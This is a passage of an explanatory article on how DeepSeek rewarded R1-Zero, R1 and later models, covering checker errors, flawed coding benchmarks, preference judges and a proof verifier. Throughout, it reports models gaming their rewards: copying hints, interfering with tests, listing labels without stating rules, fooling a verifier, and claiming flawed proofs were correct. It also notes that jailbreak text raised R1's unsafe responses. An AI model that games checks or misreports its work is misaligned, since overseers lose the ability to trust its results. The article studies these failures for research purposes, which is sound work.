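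Moya and colleagues then trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that ended in the correct two digits but began wrongly, so the model could pass by copying it. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of responses, 30% of which were wrong answers that the checker would accept. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers deliberately made cheating easy, so the result doesn't show how often it would happen with an ordinary checker.

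The reward curve from that run would look like a success, and their proof shows why further analysis wouldn't help. Two worlds could have the same questions, responses and verdicts even if every accepted response were correct in one and some were wrong in the other. The training records would be identical, so no method that uses only the record could tell the two worlds apart.

Outside information about correctness solves the problem. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to correct the training, accuracy reached 95.2%. Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler approach, using a perfect checker for some of the training steps. Using it once every 10 steps mostly fixed the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step.

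### Flawed tests for code

Checking code is harder because a task can have many correct solutions and a test suite can check only some of their behaviour. OpenAI found serious problems even in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues. It selected these issues in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after experienced engineers had reviewed each candidate three times independently.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, in which at least six engineers reviewed each problem. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected working solutions. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. But the audit still found such tests in at least 82 problems, about 16% of the benchmark. R1-Zero's score on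 the benchmark may therefore understate its ability.

SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the tasks came from real software projects and were often too strict, too vague or misleading.

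Tests can also be too lenient. In *Checking the Checkers*, Rajan (2026) looked for incorrect fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified and found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Some of these fixes took repeated attempts to find, so the figure measures how often an exploitable gap exists, not how often a model would find it by chance. But a policy in reinforcement learning also makes repeated attempts, so it could find such gaps too.

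None of these audits covered DeepSeek's training tests. Most of R1-Zero's code questions were contest problems, which state the required output precisely and usually have many correct submissions. DeepSeek used such submissions to discard faulty tests when it prepared R1's cold-start data. R1-Zero's bug-fixing problems came from GitHub issues, which usually have only one official fix, so it is hard to notice when a test rejects every other correct solution. These problems are more likely than the contest problems to have had the flaws that OpenAI found.

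### Models that learned to pass the tests without solving the task

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) studied an environment in which a model could earn the reward either by solving the task or by interfering with the tests. *Checking the Checkers* reports that they trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, and that two of these learned to cheat and their true performance stopped improving. In another experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which involved cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Cheating peaked at 80% to 90% of responses.

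This is good evidence that a reward from running code doesn't prevent hacking by itself. It is weaker evidence about R1-Zero, because most of the models didn't learn to cheat and DeepSeek's contest problems had hidden tests. But for the bug-fixing problems, the policy received the unit tests along with the faulty code. This could have made it easier to write code that did little more than pass the tests, and DeepSeek hasn't reported whether that happened.

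The fine-tuning result may matter more for R1, whose cold-start data came from R1-Zero responses that had passed DeepSeek's checks. A response that exploits a flaw in a check also passes it, so this filtering wouldn't remove any exploits that R1-Zero had learned.

Incomplete tests don't always lead to hacking. In another experiment covered in *Checking the Checkers*, Zhang (2026) trained a model on MBPP's original tests, which let some wrong programs through. The training reward was too high, but accuracy on unseen problems didn't suffer, and the tests didn't accept wrong programs more often over 800 steps. The model apparently found no general way to get wrong programs accepted. Exploiting a gap in one problem's tests helps little on other problems, whereas a way of interfering with the testing software works on all of them.

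### What "resistant to hacking" can mean

DeepSeek's claim that rules resist manipulation is easier to defend if it means that the policy can't find an easy, repeatable way to get wrong answers accepted. It can't mean that rule-based checkers make few mistakes, since they often reject correct answers. Resistance in this sense depends on the task and the policy as well as the checker. Comparing a short whole number with a hidden reference answer should be very resistant, because without the correct number the policy can only guess. Guessing succeeds more often on multiple-choice questions, but still no more often than chance allows. Unit tests are less resistant, especially if the policy can see or change them.

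A rule-based checker can work exactly as written and still measure the wrong thing. Helff and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied puzzles in which a model had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The checker, a fixed program, tested only whether the response gave the right label for each example. Trained models often listed the labels without stating a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

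*Checking the Checkers* concludes that it is sound to choose rule-based rewards for their resistance to hacking, partly because false positives do more harm than false negatives. In an experiment by Rad and colleagues with J fixed at 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors. But the evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few policies had more than 32 billion parameters. R1-Zero was much larger and wrote millions of responses during training, so it had more chances to come across a rare flaw.

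DeepSeek hasn't published false-positive or false-negative rates for any of R1-Zero's checkers, or reported how many accepted responses were wrong on inspection and whether that share changed during training. R1-Zero's strong AIME results provide some indirect reassurance about mathematics. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a policy that had mainly learned to exploit a flaw in the training checker would do badly. The code results are less reassuring because the benchmarks, like the training checkers, have incomplete tests.

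Measuring the error rates directly would take little work compared with the training run. If experts identified 500 correct responses and the checker had rejected 14% of them, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. The sample would need to include responses from late in training, because a policy may learn to exploit a flaw that rarely appeared in its early responses.

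## Tasks without checkable answers, and how DeepSeek rewarded them after R1-Zero

R1-Zero's reward covered only mathematics, code, science and logic, so even a checker that made no mistakes could not have rewarded other tasks. On those tasks, the model's results ranged from much better than DeepSeek-V3's to far worse.

### R1-Zero's scores on other tasks

Guo and colleagues compare R1-Zero with V3-Base and V3, but they don't give every score for V3-Base. DeepSeek made V3 from V3-Base with fine-tuning and a more conventional round of reinforcement learning.

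| Benchmark | What it tests | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval | Following instructions about format | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Everyday requests, with a language model as judge | – | 70.0 | 24.7 |
| Arena-Hard | Harder requests, with a language model as judge | – | 85.5 | 53.6 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code | – | 49.6 | 12.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | – | 59.1 | 75.8 |
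| FRAMES | Questions that require long documents | – | 73.3 | 82.3 |
| SimpleQA | Short questions about obscure facts | 20.1 | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| CLUEWSC | Working out what Chinese pronouns refer to | 82.7 | 90.9 | 93.1 |

V3's lead in the first four rows could have several causes, since V3 had fine-tuning and preference rewards that R1-Zero lacked. IF-Eval is easier to interpret because the base model also has a score, and R1-Zero scored 12 points lower. Rule-based training seems to have made the model worse at following instructions about format. For 10,400 steps, training rewarded the same layout for every question, and nothing in the reward preserved the model's ability to produce others.

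R1-Zero scored higher than V3-Base on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (88.8% against 87.1%), but slightly lower on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of that test (85.6% against 86.2%). The answer goes on the last line in MMLU but has to be in JSON, a structured data format, in MMLU-Redux. Some of R1-Zero's errors on MMLU-Redux may have been invalid JSON rather than wrong answers, but Guo and colleagues don't break down the errors.

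The AlpacaEval score may understate R1-Zero's ability. DeepSeek showed the judge only the part of each response after the reasoning, to stop long responses from influencing it, and R1-Zero put only the final answer there. A judge would often prefer a full explanation to a bare answer, even if R1-Zero's hidden reasoning contained everything the user needed.

Rules could have rewarded some of the missing skills. A program can check many instructions about format, and *Tülu 3* had already used such prompts with verifiable rewards. In DeepSeek's Aider test, the model had to write its changes as a "diff", a strict format for listing edits, so trouble with formatting may also be a large part of why it scored only 12.2%. These scores partly reflect which questions DeepSeek chose for training.

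The gains in the lower half of the table are more surprising. The GPQA gain is the least surprising of these, because R1-Zero probably trained on thousands of multiple-choice science questions. But none of the four types of training question resembles FRAMES, and R1-Zero still beat V3 on it by nine points. R1-Zero also gained ten points over its base model on SimpleQA, although reinforcement learning on mathematics and code teaches few obscure facts. Perhaps longer reasoning helps the model recall what it learned in pretraining. But R1-Zero scored slightly lower than V3 on the Chinese version of SimpleQA (66.4% against 68.0%).

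Pretraining probably limits how far such gains can spread. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models on synthetic arithmetic problems set in different contexts, such as a zoo or a school. Half of the reinforcement-learning questions used a context that was rare in pretraining. Reinforcement learning didn't help in that context when it was almost absent from the pretraining data, but when it made up at least 1% of the data, the model learned to solve much harder problems in it. V3-Base's pretraining data included nearly every subject, which may be why better reasoning helped it on subjects that the reward didn't cover.

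### One round of rule-based training, before and after

Comparing intermediate versions of R1 is a cleaner test than the comparison with V3. DeepSeek evaluated one version, Dev1, after fine-tuning on the cold-start examples, and another, Dev2, after the first round of reinforcement learning, which used rule-based rewards and a small reward for keeping to one language. The scores come from Guo and colleagues.

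| Benchmark | Dev1 | Dev2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.5 | 63.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 74.1 | 83.8 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 6.7 | 25.6 |
| IF-Eval | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| Arena-Hard | 77.0 | 73.2 |

Mathematics, code and general knowledge improved a lot. Instruction-following hardly changed, and scores on the two tests judged by a language model moved in opposite directions. Guo and colleagues conclude that this kind of training has limited influence on how well the model's answers match user preferences, which seems right.

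DeepSeek was able to repair some of the damage with little data. Dev1, trained on only a few thousand examples, scored 71.7% on IF-Eval and 50.1% on AlpacaEval, far above R1-Zero. Its AIME score was much lower, at 59.0% against R1-Zero's 77.9%, but later stages made up the whole loss.

### Language mixing

R1-Zero occasionally switched between English and Chinese while it reasoned. Guo and colleagues suggest this came from V3-Base's pretraining data, which was mostly in those two languages.

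To discourage this in R1, DeepSeek added a third rule-based reward:

**language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning**

If the reasoning for an English question contains 1,000 words and 30 of them are Chinese, the response earns a score of 0.97. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward for both reasoning and general questions.

The language reward has its greatest effect on questions that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong, much as a small format reward does. Suppose all 16 responses in a group are correct and use the tags, but half score 1.00 for language and the other half score 0.97. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the first half get an advantage of +1 and the second half −1. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the same difference of 0.03 matters little next to an accuracy reward of 1.

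DeepSeek tested the language reward on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that it had fine-tuned on R1's output. It trained this model for about 5,000 more steps, with and without the reward. The model mixed languages more and more without the reward, while consistency stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and made coding scores slightly lower. DeepSeek kept it because people find the output easier to read.

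Language mixing therefore got worse under the other rewards, which suggests it wasn't only a habit left over from pretraining. Mixed reasoning may be correct slightly more often, perhaps because some ideas are shorter in one language. The small loss on code fits this, but one comparison on a small model is weak evidence. Even with the language consistency reward, R1 may still reason and reply in English when a user writes in a language other than English or Chinese.

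### Why DeepSeek left some tasks out

Guo and colleagues attribute R1-Zero's success to hard questions, "a reliable verifier" and enough computing power. They describe several tasks that lacked one of these, for quite different reasons:

| Task | Can a program check the result? | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Structured output, tool use | Yes | DeepSeek hadn't yet built the training environments |
| Software engineering | Yes, with tests | The tests take too long to run |
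| Proofs in ordinary prose | No, though experts can | Expert time is scarce |
| Creative writing | No | Readers disagree about what is good |

The first two obstacles are engineering problems. Guo and colleagues say it isn't hard to build environments for structured output and tools, and they expected to do so for the next version.

Slow tests can greatly lengthen training. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million responses during training. If each were a bug fix that took ten minutes to test, the testing would take roughly 880,000 machine-hours, or 37 days on 1,000 machines working in parallel. R1-Zero's whole run lasted about eight days. Guo and colleagues propose either continuing training while the tests run in the background or using the tests only to select good examples for fine-tuning, which requires far fewer tests.

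More computing power doesn't solve the problem of how to reward writing, because there is no test to check it against. Guo and colleagues call reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge. For R1, they relied on supervised examples from human annotators and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek is far more optimistic about tasks that do have a verifier. It thinks machines trained with reinforcement learning are likely to surpass people on any such task, however complex it is for humans. This claim seems too strong, because even a perfect checker gives GRPO nothing to learn from if every response fails, and the policy may never succeed on many hard tasks.

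### R1's preference models

In R1's final round of training, DeepSeek used neural reward models to score responses to general requests for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 steps because of the risk of reward hacking.

Helpfulness scores rose sharply in that round, with Arena-Hard going from 75.6% to 92.3%. Part of this gain may reflect how DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model. V3 labelled the training pairs using Arena-Hard's own judge prompt, so R1 learned to satisfy criteria very close to those of the test. The test used a different judge, GPT-4, which makes the overlap less serious but doesn't remove it.

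DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe". On DeepSeek's own test set, 25.2% of R1's responses were unsafe, compared with 17.6% of V3's. When the researchers added text designed to get around a model's safeguards, the figures rose to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3. A separate filtering system reduced R1's figures to 8.5% without that text and 4.3% with it, so most of the protection came from outside the model. R1 might have been less safe without the safety reward, but Guo and colleagues didn't report results for that case.

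### A judge that writes its own criteria

Three months after releasing R1, DeepSeek published a different kind of reward model for general requests. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of DeepSeek-GRM, a language model that explains its scores. It reads a request and one or more responses, writes down the principles that matter for that request, critiques each response against them, and gives each a score from 1 to 10. For a letter of condolence, it might write that warmth matters most and that the letter shouldn't give advice, then give a lower score to a letter that tells the bereaved person to take up a hobby.

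Good principles seem to help. In an early test, Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, picked the better response in 59.1% of difficult chat examples. Its accuracy rose to 64.0% when it first wrote its own principles, and to 68.0% when it used principles that the researchers had filtered. The last figure is somewhat inflated because the filter kept only principles that had led to the right verdict.

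The researchers then trained the judge itself with a rule-based reward. They took responses that already had preference labels, let the judge score them, and used GRPO with this rule:

**reward = 1 if the judge gives the highest score to the response labelled best, otherwise −1**

A rule can check whether a judge's verdict on a letter of condolence matches a stored label, even though nobody can write a rule for what makes such a letter good. For a single response, the judge's score had to match the label exactly. The labels still contain people's opinions and mistakes. Unlike R1-Zero's training, the judge's training had no format reward. It used a stronger KL penalty to keep the judge's output in the right form.

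Because the judge's principles vary from one attempt to the next, its judgements can also be combined by voting. Liu, Wang and colleagues ran it up to 32 times on the same responses and added up the scores. They also trained a second network, a meta reward model, to predict which judgements were correct, and counted only the half it rated most likely to be correct. The table compares the results with those of GPT-4o and a conventional reward model, which DeepSeek built on the same Gemma model and which produces only a score.

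| Reward model | Average over four benchmark scores | Tasks with verifiable answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 69.9 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 71.0 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 votes | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 57.6 |
| Conventional reward model | 68.6 | 66.7 |

DeepSeek-GRM did best overall, but the conventional model beat it on tasks with verifiable answers. This is a good argument for DeepSeek's approach of scoring with rules where possible and using a judge for the rest. On a sample of 300 examples, R1 did worse at judging than a smaller DeepSeek model with basic training as a judge, so a model that is good at solving problems isn't necessarily good at assessing answers.

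Voting would require a lot of computation in training. With 32 votes per question, a run as long as R1-Zero's would need about 10.6 million written judgements, even if each judgement covered all 16 responses to a question. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency is a problem.

DeepSeek-GRM's developers left its use in reinforcement learning for future work, so its resistance to reward hacking is unknown. The benchmarks used to evaluate it all use fixed responses. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier also did well on fixed responses, but their policy later learned to fool it with a single brace.

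### When the right answer isn't enough

Proofs are a better test of whether a neural network can supply the reward, because a proof is either valid or invalid. They also expose a weakness in R1-Zero's accuracy reward, which gave a correct final answer the full score even when the reasoning was faulty.

If software generates the problems, a program can check the reasoning too. Zhang and colleagues built each arithmetic problem from a graph of its quantities, so a program could compare every step of a solution with the graph. They report that rewarding correct steps reduced reward hacking and improved accuracy. DeepSeek's claim that process reward models inevitably lead to hacking was about learned networks, whereas these step checks were fixed rules. However, the models in the experiment had only 100 million parameters, and real proofs don't come with a graph of the correct steps.

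DeepSeek left proofs out of R1-Zero's training because it couldn't check them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observed that models trained on final answers still wrote many invalid proofs and often judged them valid, even when the errors were obvious. They trained a language model to check ordinary written proofs and used its scores to reward another model that wrote them.

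The verifier reads a problem and a proof, with no reference solution. It lists any errors and gives a score according to a rubric, a set of written grading criteria:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a fatal error or a serious gap

To train it, DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from online archives of mathematics contests and had an existing model write proofs. Mathematicians graded a sample of these. The verifier then practised grading with GRPO, and its reward depended on how close it came to the expert's score:

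**reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)**

The format term is 1 if the response contains the required phrases and a score in a box, and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek added R1-Zero's two rewards, so a response could earn something for format alone. Here it multiplies the two terms, so a well-formatted response earns nothing if its score is completely wrong.

### Checking the verifier

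Like R1-Zero's reward, this one could give full marks for a right answer reached through bad reasoning. Suppose a proof makes a fatal error on line 7 and the expert gives it 0. A verifier that also gave it 0 would receive full marks, even if it had cited a nonexistent error on line 3. A proof-writer that relied on the verifier's comments would then fix the wrong line.

Shao and colleagues dealt with this by training a meta-verifier, which checks whether the errors the verifier reports exist and whether they justify its score. Mathematicians again provided the first labels, this time by grading the verifier's analyses. The meta-verifier's score then became a third factor in the verifier's reward, so inventing errors no longer earned the verifier a higher reward.

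The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier graded those analyses, and the verifier had been trained to earn high grades from it. Some of the improvement could be like that in Gao and colleagues' proxy scores, which kept rising after true quality had started to fall. Grades from mathematicians who hadn't taken part in the training would be more convincing.

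As the proof-writer improved, its mistakes became subtler and the verifier needed new examples. The researchers found a way to label these automatically:

1. The verifier analyses the same proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports errors, the meta-verifier checks it several times, and the majority decides whether the errors are real.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a real error, it gets 1. Otherwise, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

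This works because confirming an error is easier than finding one. If the verifier detects a subtle mistake only 20% of the time, the chance that it misses the mistake in every one of eight readings is 17%, and for 64 readings it is less than one in a million. These figures assume the readings are independent, and more readings don't help with a kind of mistake the verifier never detects.

In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels completely replaced human ones. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with experts' judgements but don't give a figure.

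### Paying the model to admit its mistakes

The proof-writer had a habit of its own. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found errors. They therefore rewarded honest assessment as well as good proofs:

**reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score)**

The assessment score is high if the model's own grade is close to the verifier's and the meta-verifier gives the model's reasons a high score. The table shows the total reward for a well-formatted response, assuming that an honest assessment gets full marks from the meta-verifier.

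| Verifier's score for the proof | Model gives the same score | Model claims a perfect proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

The model always earns more reward for admitting a mistake than for hiding it, and more still for fixing it. The second part of the reward also helps with very hard problems. R1-Zero learned nothing from the accuracy reward when all its answers to a question were wrong. Here, if all the proofs in a group fail but the model admits this in some of its responses, those responses get a positive advantage, and the model at least learns to recognise failure.

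This is useful after training too, because the model can keep revising a proof until it finds no more errors. For the hardest problems, the researchers started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. In each round, they paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses, and the model wrote a revised proof for every pair. They stopped after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 analyses. If every revised proof also received 64 analyses, one round would require about 33,000 analyses per problem.

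### The results on proofs

Mathematicians graded the final proofs for three competitions:

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (for undergraduates) | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

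The first two results are at gold-medal level. On the Putnam, the model scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. These results are impressive for a model whose reward came from a neural network, and reward hacking does not easily explain them. The search selected proofs that the verifier scored highly, so if the verifier had a weakness that the proof-writer could exploit, many of the selected proofs should have exploited it. But the experts found that proofs that passed all 64 checks were correct. When the model failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its own proof.

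But the sample is only 24 problems, and solutions to the 2024 competitions had been public for about a year. The 2025 Olympiad is the better test in that respect.

Other comparisons in *DeepSeekMath-V2* deserve less weight. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league, DeepSeek's own verifier scored the model's proofs above those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the model had an obvious advantage because it was trained to satisfy that verifier. Human experts graded the proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems from Google DeepMind's researchers, though each company used its own graders. DeepSeek's model beat DeepMind's best system on the basic half and was competitive on the advanced half.

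### Managing the risk of hacking

DeepSeek had rejected neural reward models for R1-Zero partly because it would have had to keep retraining them, but it accepted that work for proofs. In each round, DeepSeek first improved the verifier, then used it to train the proof-writer, whose new proofs became material for training the next verifier. DeepSeek had tried something similar in 2024 with the reward model in *DeepSeekMath*. The new verifier's advantage is that it must describe the errors it finds, so a person or another model can check whether they are there.

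These methods make hacking harder but don't rule it out. The verifier, the meta-verifier and the proof-writer are all language models from the same family, and in later rounds the verifier started from a checkpoint that had also learned to write proofs, so they may well overlook the same mistakes. Repeated checks protect against random oversights, which were the less dangerous kind in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. Catching mistakes that all these models miss requires a check from outside the family, and in the last two rounds no human supplied any labels.

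The most informative evidence would be a chart of the verifier's scores and experts' scores for the same proofs throughout training. If the two rose together, the verifier was probably sound. If the verifier's scores kept rising after the experts' scores levelled off, the proof-writer was learning to exploit the verifier. Grading 100 proofs at each of ten points in training would take 1,000 expert grades, which is modest for a project that already employed mathematicians as graders.

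The same approach probably would not work for creative writing. The verifier and meta-verifier depend on mathematicians being able to agree on whether a reported error is real, whereas two good editors can disagree about whether a story's ending is a flaw. A meta-verifier for stories could learn what one group of editors tends to object to, but a policy trained on its scores for thousands of steps might end up writing only for those editors.
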